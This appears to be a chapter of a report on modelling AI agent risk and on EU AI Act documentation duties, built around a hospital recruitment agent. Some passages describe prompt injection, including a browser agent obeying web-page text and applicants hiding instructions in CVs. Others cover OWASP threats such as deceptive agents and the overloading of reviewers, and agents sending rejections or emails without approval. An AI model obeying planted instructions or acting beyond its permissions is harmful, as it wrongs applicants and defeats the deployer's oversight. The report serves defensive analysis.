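Analysts have to judge how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, and the combined figure might then describe no realistic event.

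The estimates for a world without AI come mostly from past data, such as incident reports and historical rates. Specialists then review the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that a review can catch bad figures.

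Information about the AI comes from evaluations. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) because they are cheap and can be run on every new model. *Uplift studies* compare how well people do with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider them more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

No data directly link a benchmark score to the success of a real attack, so experts estimate the connection. They estimate each quantity by supposing that attackers have full access to an AI and that a particular test task is the hardest it can complete. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They make these estimates separately, then discuss them as a group and may revise them.

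*Monte Carlo simulation* then carries the uncertainty into the final result. A computer draws one value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible totals, which supports statements such as "there is a 90% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". The spread shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much the damage might vary by chance from year to year.

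The average of an estimate depends on its range as well as its most likely value. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the fitted range and m is the most likely value. With a range from 1 to 15 and a most likely value of 2, the average is 4. If the range shrinks to between 1 and 3 and the most likely value stays the same, the average falls to 2.

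### Nine estimates for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They found that AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated yearly damage in seven of the nine. The estimates were significantly higher still when they assumed an AI that could solve every task in their two benchmarks.

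The other two estimates fell, for reasons that show how fragile such figures can be. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. For the rest, the team had a language model play five different experts. In the two scenarios where risk fell, the simulated experts judged that AI tools of the time would mostly hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates for a world without AI. As in the example above, such ranges lower the average even if the best guesses change little.

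The team compared human and simulated experts on the one scenario both had assessed. For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were as much as 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these estimates together, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The human panel also had only nine members, out of 43 experts the team approached. One of them gave a figure three times lower than the estimate for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate.

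Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and suggest that future versions multiply the result by the probability of getting past its safeguards. The same model could therefore have a different risk figure on a well-guarded service than as a free download, even before anyone builds an agent from it.

### Which terms the deployer changes

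Once a model is part of an agent, the deployer controls much of the formula. The table compares two hospitals that use the same agent, built on the same model. All the figures are invented.

| Term | Hospital A | Hospital B | What B does differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 2,000 | 10,000 | Uses the agent for every vacancy, not only nursing posts |
| The agent wrongly rejects an applicant without instructions | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | Tells the agent to fill every interview slot by a deadline |
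| Nobody stops the rejection in time | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | Checks a sample once a week; at A, a recruiter approves each rejection |
| The applicant does not get back in | 5 in 10 | 8 in 10 | Lets the agent close applications permanently |
| Applicants expected to lose a chance each year | 1 | 216 | |

Hospital B's higher volume explains only a fivefold difference. The rest comes from its instructions, permissions and checks. Tools also matter, because the agent could not send these rejections itself without access to email.

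The terms also affect each other. A recruiter who approves five rejections a day might read each application, but one with fifty to approve might not. If Hospital A expanded to 10,000 applications without adding recruiters, multiplying its old result by five would probably underestimate the harm.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses the same idea with three terms: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. In the paper's invented example, a bank assesses 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures lead to harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, the same model fails at the same rate,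 but only 15% of failures lead to harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000.

Srivastava and Sah suggest that the failure rate is mainly the developer's responsibility and the spread from failure to harm mainly the deployer's. This division is a useful starting point but too simple, because they count data errors and unusual cases as failures, and both depend on who applies to the bank. Their formula also assumes that the failure rate does not change with the level of automation, which they acknowledge might be wrong. They have not yet tested it on real incidents.

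The example also largely leaves out applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, and this gap matters for a deployer's record. The $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the bank's reputation, so a wrongful refusal adds to the total only if it costs the bank money. The human review covers only large approvals, so these applicants get no review.

### Why a developer's figure does not transfer

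A developer's estimate therefore applies to the volume, tools and checks the developer assumed. If Hospital B copied Hospital A's accurate figure into its own record, it would report one lost opportunity when it should expect 216. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring agents, similarly concludes that an insurer cannot set a price from the model's identity alone, because the same model causes different losses with different customers, tasks and assets.

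The developer may also have no figure for the harm in question. Murray and colleagues designed their method for the four systemic risks that the Code of Practice specifies, and do not claim that it works for bias or effects on the labour market.

Even a correct average for one hospital can understate the risk for the applicants most at risk. Night-shift nurses are more likely than other applicants to reply late, and more likely to be asleep while they could still ask for reinstatement, so their risk could be several times the average. The hospital needs to calculate their risk separately.

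Some of the developer's work is still useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a 2026 expert workshop suggested that the structure of a risk model often transfers better between settings than its raw values. The hospital could take the list of steps from the developer and fill in its own figures. It might also start from the developer's rate of unrequested actions, if it knows which tools and instructions the developer used in the test.

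A deployer can get its own figures by testing the agent together with the people who will supervise it. *READY or Not* (2026) describes how to do this for a single workflow, such as checking patients for kidney injury after a scan that uses contrast dye. The tester looks for the cheapest rule for when people must step in that keeps risk within set limits, then tests that rule unchanged on new cases. The results hold only under the stated conditions of use.

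Once the agent is in use, a deployer can compare incidents before and after adding a safeguard. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses this comparison to estimate the safeguard's effect, separating the risk an agent creates from the risk that remains after safeguards. If incidents fall from 50 to 10, the estimated remaining risk is a fifth of the original. But this estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a quieter recruitment season.

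### What specialists still dispute

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance attended the workshop. Several of the report's authors had helped develop the methods discussed, which makes the report's long list of unsolved problems more convincing.

Steps may fail together, but most current models treat their quantities as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose two recruiters each miss 10% of wrongful rejections. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they trust the agent in the same kinds of case, the figure could be close to 10%. Modelling these connections soon becomes difficult, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

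Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can show how steps interact, but when data are poor it may give only a false sense of accuracy. Because no set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong, many estimates may be lower limits. A lower limit can help an organisation choose between safeguards, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. Predictions about catastrophes are especially hard to check against events, because the events have not happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by comparing the estimate for one step with the result of an uplift study. They can also check whether the conclusions hold when the assumptions change slightly.

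Simulated experts would make estimates much cheaper, but some participants doubted their validity. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using language models to judge the risks of language models is circular. They favour using several risk models side by side. If the models produce different damage estimates but the same safeguard works best in all of them, a decision-maker still learns something useful.

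Applications and wrongful rejections are common enough for the hospital to count, so it can check its estimates within months, which nobody can do for a catastrophic attack.

### Numbers or bands

Touzet and colleagues argue for using numbers where possible because they make it easier to compare risks, find the step where a safeguard would do most good, and show how uncertain an estimate is. They also make mistakes easier to find, since a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is easier to disprove than a prediction that it will rise "significantly". Numbers can also set enforceable limits, as in US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

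Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones. Srivastava and Sah provide an example when they discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure causes harm, then work backwards from the actual loss to a 98% probability of failure. But a single loss cannot show how likely it was, so the 98% follows entirely from the assumptions.

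Bands avoid some of this false precision. The UK government's National Risk Register places threats in categories of likelihood and impact, and Wisakanto and colleagues similarly use broad risk levels for pathways. For agents, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes scores from 1 to 10 for impact and from 1 to 5 for autonomy. An agent scores 1 for autonomy if a person must approve every action, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. These scores depend on the deployment as much as probabilities do, since Hospital A's agent would score higher for autonomy if the hospital dropped its approval step. Bands can also hide a tenfold difference between two risks.

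An organisation can combine approaches. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that runs from naming a hazard to producing a full set of probability curves. One of the lower levels is a plausible upper limit on the harm to the groups most affected. A hospital could estimate that limit for night-shift nurses without running a simulation. It could then use numbers for what it can count, such as applications and reversed rejections, and broad bands for the rest.

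A deployer could manipulate both numbers and bands. As *agent-risk* (2026) warns, it could define a loss, or set the acceptable margin, in whatever way gets its agent approved. For instance, the hospital might count only upheld complaints and so miss every applicant who accepted a wrongful rejection and applied elsewhere. The paper recommends writing down the definitions and the decision rule before looking at the results.

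## What developers tell the organisations that build and use agents

The rate of unrequested actions that a developer measures is useful to the hospital only if somebody passes it on, along with details of the tools and instructions used in the test. The AI Act gives the hospital no right to ask the developer for this information. The developer must inform the software firm that builds on its model, and the software firm must inform the hospital. The developer gives its fullest account of the risks to the AI Office, not to the software firm or the hospital.

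| Document | Author | Recipient | Required information about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for system providers (Annex XII) | Model developer | Companies that build on the model | Enough for a "good understanding" of capabilities and limitations, but no listed item on known risks or test results |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Model developer | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Results of the developer's evaluations |
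| Safety and Security Model Report | Developer of a model with systemic risk that has signed the Code of Practice | AI Office | Full assessment of systemic risks |
| Public summary of the Model Report | The same developer | Anyone | High-level results and safeguards, and only in some cases |
| System card | Usually the model developer | Anyone | The AI Act does not prescribe the contents |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks |

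### What the software firm receives

Developers of general-purpose models must generally keep two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. One, which authorities can request, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that those companies must receive from a model's developer. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can become part of, its acceptable use policy, its licence and its architecture. It must also give the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data. The recruitment firm could use this information to work out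 how long a CV the model can read. But the list doesn't require the developer to mention that the model acts before approval more often when a task has a deadline.

The list is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page explains that a model's developer has a particular responsibility towards the companies that build systems on it, because one model may form the basis for a range of systems. The recruitment firm must manage the risks of a high-risk system, so it can reasonably argue that a developer who knows about the deadline problem has to disclose it. The argument depends on how the AI Office interprets "good understanding", which the Act does not define. The developer can also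 reply that its trade secrets and confidential business information remain protected despite this duty.

The two documentation duties do not apply to models with a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A firm that builds on a smaller open model may therefore receive no Annex XII documentation, although it can run any tests it likes on its own copy.

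### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice turns these lists into a form. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced it in March 2025 so that developers could record the necessary information in one place. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, system providers or some combination of them, so developers can give each recipient the relevant parts. Figures on energy consumption, for example, are only for the authorities.

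The form does not collect the detailed safety results of the most capable models. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* states that the form covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI. The second section of Annex XI covers the evaluation strategies and results expected from developers of models with systemic risk, and the Code addresses that section in its safety and security chapter. A recruitment firm could therefore receive a correctly completed form and still not know how the model behaved in any safety test.

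The recruitment firm can ask for more information than the form contains. Under Measure 1.2 of the transparency chapter, signatories publish contact details for such requests. They must supply additional information if a system provider needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. These requests are probably more useful to the firm than the form, but only if it asks specific questions. If it asks "What are the model's risks?", it is likely to get a link to a general policy. A better question would be how often the model sent messages without approval in tests with access to email, and what instructions it had at the time.

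The right to ask comes from a voluntary code, although many of the largest developers have signed it. AAIF lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. Recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, a point on which commentators had disagreed. A developer can rely on the completed form to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find its documentation inadequate.

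### The Model Report and what the public sees

Developers that have signed the safety and security chapter put their analysis of systemic risk in a *Safety and Security Model Report*. The report contains the risk pathways, test results and estimates behind the decision to release a model. They normally send it to the AI Office by the time they release the model, but the Code does not require them to send it to system providers or deployers.

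Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may leave out details if publishing them would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts under the Code as similarly safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

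Publication therefore depends on whether it helps with systemic risk, and a hospital's need to complete its own assessment does not count. A developer might mention a tendency to act too early in the summary if it connected that tendency to loss of control, but it would have no reason to discuss interview deadlines.

Developers often disclose more in *system cards*, the public reports they issue with a model or product to describe how they tested it and what safeguards they added. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system card for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The card covers hallucinations and fairness as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A hospital that uses an agent to hire people would want to read about hallucinations and fairness, which are not among Annex XII's minimum contents.

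But the card describes OpenAI's own product. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as making a purchase. The recruitment firm could build on a similar model without either protection. The card would then help the hospital decide what to ask the firm, but its figures would be a poor basis for the hospital's record.

### What the hospital receives

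The hospital's main source is the *instructions for use*, which the provider of a high-risk system must supply in a concise, correct and comprehensible form. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
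- the measures for human oversight
- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the resources and maintenance it needs, including software updates

The third item is the closest the Act comes to giving deployers a list of scenarios, but developers only have to describe the circumstances, not the probability or severity of harm or the steps leading to it. The recruitment firm could write that "the agent may make errors when applicants reply late", which doesn't tell a hospital what to change. It would be more useful to write that the agent treats applicants who haven't replied by a deadline as having withdrawn, and that the hospital can prevent this by turning off automatic rejection.

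Other items depend on the provider's judgement. The instructions need to include the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for input data only "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain the system's output only "where applicable". A firm that has never thought of shift workers as a group will not consider it appropriate to report on them. If the figure is missing, the hospital cannot tell whether the firm found no difference or never checked.

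The accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a clear standard for right and wrong outputs, which exists for an image classifier with a labelled test set but not for many of the tasks agents perform. The recruitment firm could report that the agent ranks CVs as experts do a hypothetical 94% of the time. This would satisfy the requirement for a metric without showing how often the agent wrongly rejects a candidate.

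Article 13 also has no separate item for the agent's tools and permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Deployers would benefit from the same inventory. The hospital could use it to see that the agent can permanently close an application, and ask whether the agent needs that ability.

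These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Under the amended Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment agents and the other uses in Annex III. The Act also has a grace period for products already on sale, and recital 39 of the amendment clarifies its scope. If the recruitment firm sells its first copy before that date, it can keep selling the same product to private employers without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. Agents change often, so their grace period may be short. Until the requirements apply, a hospital that wants this information has to negotiate for it in the purchase contract.

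### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose the hospital had instead bought a general office assistant to summarise documents, and a manager then connected it to the hiring records and asked it to rank nurses. This would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen: a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital would then have to manage risks, prepare technical documentation and show that the system complies, even though it did not design the assistant.

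It would need help from the assistant's original provider. The 2024 Act already required that company to cooperate and share necessary information. The 2026 amendment specifies three things that it must do where relevant:

- make available enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- inform the new provider of known limitations and *failure modes*, meaning the ways in which the system goes wrong
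- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These duties go further than Annex XII, which mentions neither failure modes nor access for testing. A law firm's note, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the new cooperation rules among provisions that first appeared in the final negotiations. No EU institution had included them in its negotiating position.

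One large exception is that the original provider owes no cooperation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never intended its summariser to rank job applicants, but it gives every seller of a general-purpose agent a reason to include such a sentence. It also removes the provider's help when an agent is furthest from the use its designers tested, even though the hospital's decision to ignore a warning does not make the applicants any safer.

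The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification may limit this tactic, because a disclaimer alone does not always keep a system out of the high-risk category. If the assistant counted as high-risk despite the disclaimer, the seller would have the duties of a high-risk provider from the start, including supplying instructions for use.

The cooperation duties in Article 25(2) bind the original provider of an AI *system*. Article 25(4) covers the model inside it. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, so the recruitment firm should be able to use this agreement to obtain the test results that Annex XII leaves out.

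How well this works will depend partly on bargaining power. A small recruitment firm may have little choice but to accept a large developer's standard terms. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, but their use is voluntary. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from the requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. If the firm downloads an open general-purpose model, it therefore needs a written agreement even with a developer it has never contacted. The licence might serve as that agreement, but licences rarely promise technical assistance.

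### How much agent developers publish

The AI Agent Index is the best available measure of what a buyer can find out without a contract. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues examined fewer agents in more depth. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 that could act with limited oversight, use tools and handle a variety of tasks, and that met thresholds for public interest or for the importance of their developers. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, using only public sources and correspondence with the companies. The results are as of 31 December 2025.

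The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For the eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, it found none for 135 of 240 (56%). The gaps were largest for the products that employers are most likely to buy.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
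| Agents that operate a browser or computer | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues could document testing by an outside party for only three. They found information on all eight safety entries only for Anthropic's Claude Code. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use each had a system card for the agent itself. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two such agents, so the definition may have shifted during the work.) For most of the others, a buyer would have to rely on documents about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that these can give false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

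HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, shows what a typical buyer might find. The company reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but it does not publish the method or results. It has certificates for security and data protection. Customers are largely responsible for the safeguards on their own agents but can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee how every agent will be used. A hospital could reasonably conclude from the certificates that its applicants' data is secure, but not that the agent treats those applicants fairly.

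The Index probably understates what business customers know, because companies may share test results with them under confidentiality agreements. Readers also can't tell from the Index whether an agent was never tested or its developer kept the results private. The team gave companies four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The study excluded agents made for a single field, so the hospital's recruitment agent would not have qualified. Smaller, specialised firms might publish less than these well-known companies, or might tell their customers more, but the Index provides no evidence for either possibility.

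### Reasons to hold information back

Some secrecy protects people, because a full account of how a model helped testers plan a cyberattack, or of the prompts that defeated its safeguards, could help an attacker. Staufer and colleagues faced a small version of this problem, since a list of poorly documented agents might point attackers to weak targets. They decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk, partly because they used only information that was already public.

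The hospital seldom needs the dangerous details. It has no use for an account of what a model knows about pathogens, and the answer to its question about unapproved emails would help an attacker very little. But both the hospital and an attacker would want to know about *prompt injection*, where somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. A job applicant could put similar instructions in a CV. If a developer published the exact wording that worked, applicants could copy it. The developer could instead disclose only that the model sometimes obeys instructions in documents, and roughly how often. That would be enough for the recruitment firm to remove hidden text and for the hospital to check the highest-ranked candidates by hand.

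Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold failure rates than to withhold training methods. A competitor learns little about how to build a model from knowing that it acts too early in a hypothetical 2% of tests. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such numbers private, because some of their customers also sell competing agents and a bad result may reduce sales. But nine of the 30 developers' products in the Index came with published scores on capability tests, often without comparable information on safety. Withholding unflattering numbers so much more often suggests that confidentiality is not the main concern.

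A better argument for caution is that a failure rate from the developer's tests may not hold at the hospital. This is a reason to publish the test conditions with the figure, and to share information after release, when the software firm has learned how the agent behaves with real customers. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that one company can sensibly take primary responsibility before a product goes on sale, but that rigid roles become counterproductive afterwards, when unforeseen harms appear.

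Developers could send the more sensitive details in confidence to system providers, who could turn them into instructions for deployers. This would suit the example of hidden text in CVs. It works less well for a model with thousands of business customers, because a document shared that widely will not stay secret for long. The hospital would also depend on the recruitment firm to disclose problems with its own product. If the firm cannot or will not supply a failure rate, the hospital should record the rate as unknown and test the agent on past applications before letting it reject anyone.

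## How to turn a general pathway into scenarios for one agent

Suppose the model's developer gives the recruitment firm a pathway in which an agent takes a step nobody asked for, no person checks it in time, and someone loses an opportunity. To turn this into a scenario, the firm has to decide which step the agent might take, who would fail to notice, and which applicants would suffer. In an open discussion, people tend to suggest failures they have already heard of. Several published methods make the search more systematic. They differ mainly in their starting point, which can be the agent's actions, the tasks in somebody's job, known threats and failures, or the categories in the law.

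### Starting from the agent's actions

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend can be a simple table. For the hospital's agent, a short version might look like this.

| Action | Data | Connected system | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants | CVs and application forms | Applicant database | Applicants, and recruiters who rely on the ranking |
| Book an interview | Names and free times | Calendar | Applicants and interviewers |
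| Send a rejection | Contact details and ranking | Email | Applicants |
| Close an application | Status of the application | Applicant database | Applicants, and the ward that needs a nurse |

Even this short list adds a possible harm to the pathway. If the agent closes good applications by mistake, a ward may stay short of staff, which could harm patients who have never heard of the agent.

Nannini and colleagues also describe the typical actions, connected systems and applicable laws for nine common kinds of agent: customer service, recruitment and HR, coding, finance, sales and marketing, research, IT operations, healthcare, and personal assistance. Their recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts emails and does a first screening by chat. The hospital could compare these actions with those of its own product and ask the firm whether the chat function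 exists and is switched on.

The inventory belongs to a twelve-step procedure for complying with EU law, numbered from 0 to 11. Seven of the steps bear directly on risk:

- **Step 1:** Find out which general-purpose model the agent uses and add the model's known limitations to the risk assessment. The provider must still look for risks that the developer did not disclose.
- **Step 2:** Decide whether the system is high-risk, and record the reasons.
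- **Step 4:** Set up continuous risk management that covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and specify which actions the agent takes alone.
- **Step 6:** Decide which actions need a person's confirmation and which ones nobody can reverse. Deployers should be able to adjust these limits.
- **Step 7:** Restrict the agent's permissions in software outside the model.
- **Step 9:** Go through the agent's tools one by one to find out which other laws apply.
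- **Step 11:** Monitor the agent after release, including for behavioural drift, a change in how it acts.

The other five steps deal with the scope of the system, quality management, data governance, product cybersecurity and the formal conformity assessment.

Step 7 is especially useful for writing scenarios because it separates what the agent has permission to do from what it has been told to do. An instruction such as "do not delete files" doesn't prevent deletion if the agent still has access to a delete function, because the model may misread the instruction or text in a document may override it. An agent that only summarises email needs permission to read messages, not to send or delete them. If the hospital's agent has permission to close applications, it could still close the wrong one, however carefully the firm words its instructions.

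In Step 9, the provider asks whether each tool processes personal data, works with a connected product (such as a smart meter) or a related service, publishes or moderates content on an online platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The hospital's email tool, for example, processes personal data. The answers show which laws apply, but none of the questions is about what an applicant could lose. The inventory therefore contains the parts of a scenario, but somebody still has to imagine what could go wrong.

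Spain's data protection authority offers a quicker way to find agents that need attention. According to Nannini and colleagues, its February 2026 guidance adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent working without human oversight should do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act autonomously in ways that affect individuals. The hospital's agent does all three if it can reject applicants by itself, since strangers write the CVs and the CVs contain personal details. Requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection would make the agent comply with the rule, provided the recruiter actually reviews each one.

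An inventory has two main weaknesses. First, it lists actions separately, but agents combine them. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences. With ten tools and five steps, that is 100,000, far more than anyone could examine individually. Second, some agents can find and connect to new tools while they run, which makes the inventory out of date. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives providers no way to compel the operators of those tools to cooperate. The hospital can avoid the second problem by insisting on a fixed list of tools.

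### Starting from the tasks in a job

A list of actions gives little information about the work around them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 2,078 tasks that involve computers, selected from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. The tasks come from 209 jobs in 20 industries.

The team put each task into a structured prompt and had a language model write risk scenarios for it. The prompt directed the model to consider three layers:

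- *Capability* covers the agent, its goals and its environment, and how they affect one another. For example, a diagnostic agent with a target for the number of cases might put off the difficult ones.
- *Human interaction* covers how people work with the agent and with each other. For example, clinical staff might feel pressure to follow an automated score against their own judgement.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects beyond the task. For example, widespread use of AI management systems might give employers more bargaining power.

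The model wrote up to five scenarios for each task. It labelled each one with the relevant part of the framework and a severity level of minimal, limited, high or critical. It also recorded whether the risk came from *automation*, where the agent does the task alone, or *augmentation*, where it helps a worker. This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task.

To check the scenarios, the team recruited 45 workers from ten occupations. Each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.03 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the full set higher, at 4.81 and 4.60.

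These 450 ratings are encouraging, but they cover only 100 different scenarios, about 1% of the total, because workers in the same job rated the same ten. The workers rated ten qualities, including usefulness and originality, but not whether the severity label was right. The four severity levels come from research on moderating language model content, not from workplace safety, so a hospital should set its own.

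Plausibility ratings also can't show what the model left out. The team found some evidence of omissions when it added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents, then sorted everything into 15 categories. One category, geopolitical and security risks, contained only real workplace incidents and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios.

The table shows some of the other categories.

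| Category | Share of generated scenarios | Labelled high or critical | Agent assists a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 88% | 69% |
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% | 17% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 70% | 9% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 89% | 26% |
| Employment displacement | 1.0% | 93% | 1% |

La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe what the model wrote, not how often the risks occur. The model, GPT-4o mini from 2024, is also old. A current model might produce a different mix and would probably write better scenarios, so the prompt is more useful to a deployer than the percentages.

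One result still deserves attention because older research on automation supports it. *Capability erosion* means that workers lose skills or stop exercising judgement because they rely on the agent. In 1,420 of the 1,782 scenarios in this category, people stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced. The pathway's middle step, "no person checks it in time", can therefore cover a recruiter who approves all rejections but no longer reads them, as well as one who is absent.

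A hospital could run a similar prompt on a current model, using the tasks its own recruiters perform. It would then need to ask people what was missing from the results, because a job description usually covers the recruiter's work and includes little about applicants. Large-scale effects are also easy to miss when the model handles one task at a time. Risks to society and to the environment each made up only 0.4% of the scenarios.

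### Starting from known threats

Security specialists begin with the ways systems have failed or could fail under attack. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, describes 17 threats to agents in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which it updated in December 2025. The document includes six questions to help readers find the relevant threats.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | The hospital's agent |
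|---|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions nobody can trace | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | False entries in memory; errors that build on earlier errors | Only if it remembers past applications |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Misuse of tools; excessive privileges; overload; unexpected code; insecure links between agents; compromised components | Yes |
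| Does it rely on authentication? | Someone impersonates a user or the agent | Yes, because recruiters log in |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulation of users | Yes, if recruiters approve rejections |
| Does it involve several interacting agents? | False messages between agents; abuse of delegation; rogue agents | No, unless the firm adds another agent |

The document gives short example scenarios for each threat. In one, an attacker alters a booking agent's request so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. The hospital can adapt this by substituting its own tools and asking what a wrong number or name would do in each.

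Most of the threats involve an attacker. The clearest exception is misaligned behaviour, which can arise without malicious input, but many of the others could also happen by accident. OWASP describes an attacker who exhausts human reviewers with too many decisions and artificial deadlines until they approve things carelessly. Three hundred applications arriving the day before a deadline could have the same effect. A deployer can get more from the list by asking whether ordinary work could lead to the same result as each attack.

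OWASP also publishes a shorter list. The announcement of that list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes a real incident for six of the ten entries, among them hijacked goals, misused tools and corrupted memory. These incidents are stronger evidence that a failure can happen than a language model's scenario, although the announcement doesn't show how often such failures occur. It includes no incident for the entry closest to the hospital's problem, in which an agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.

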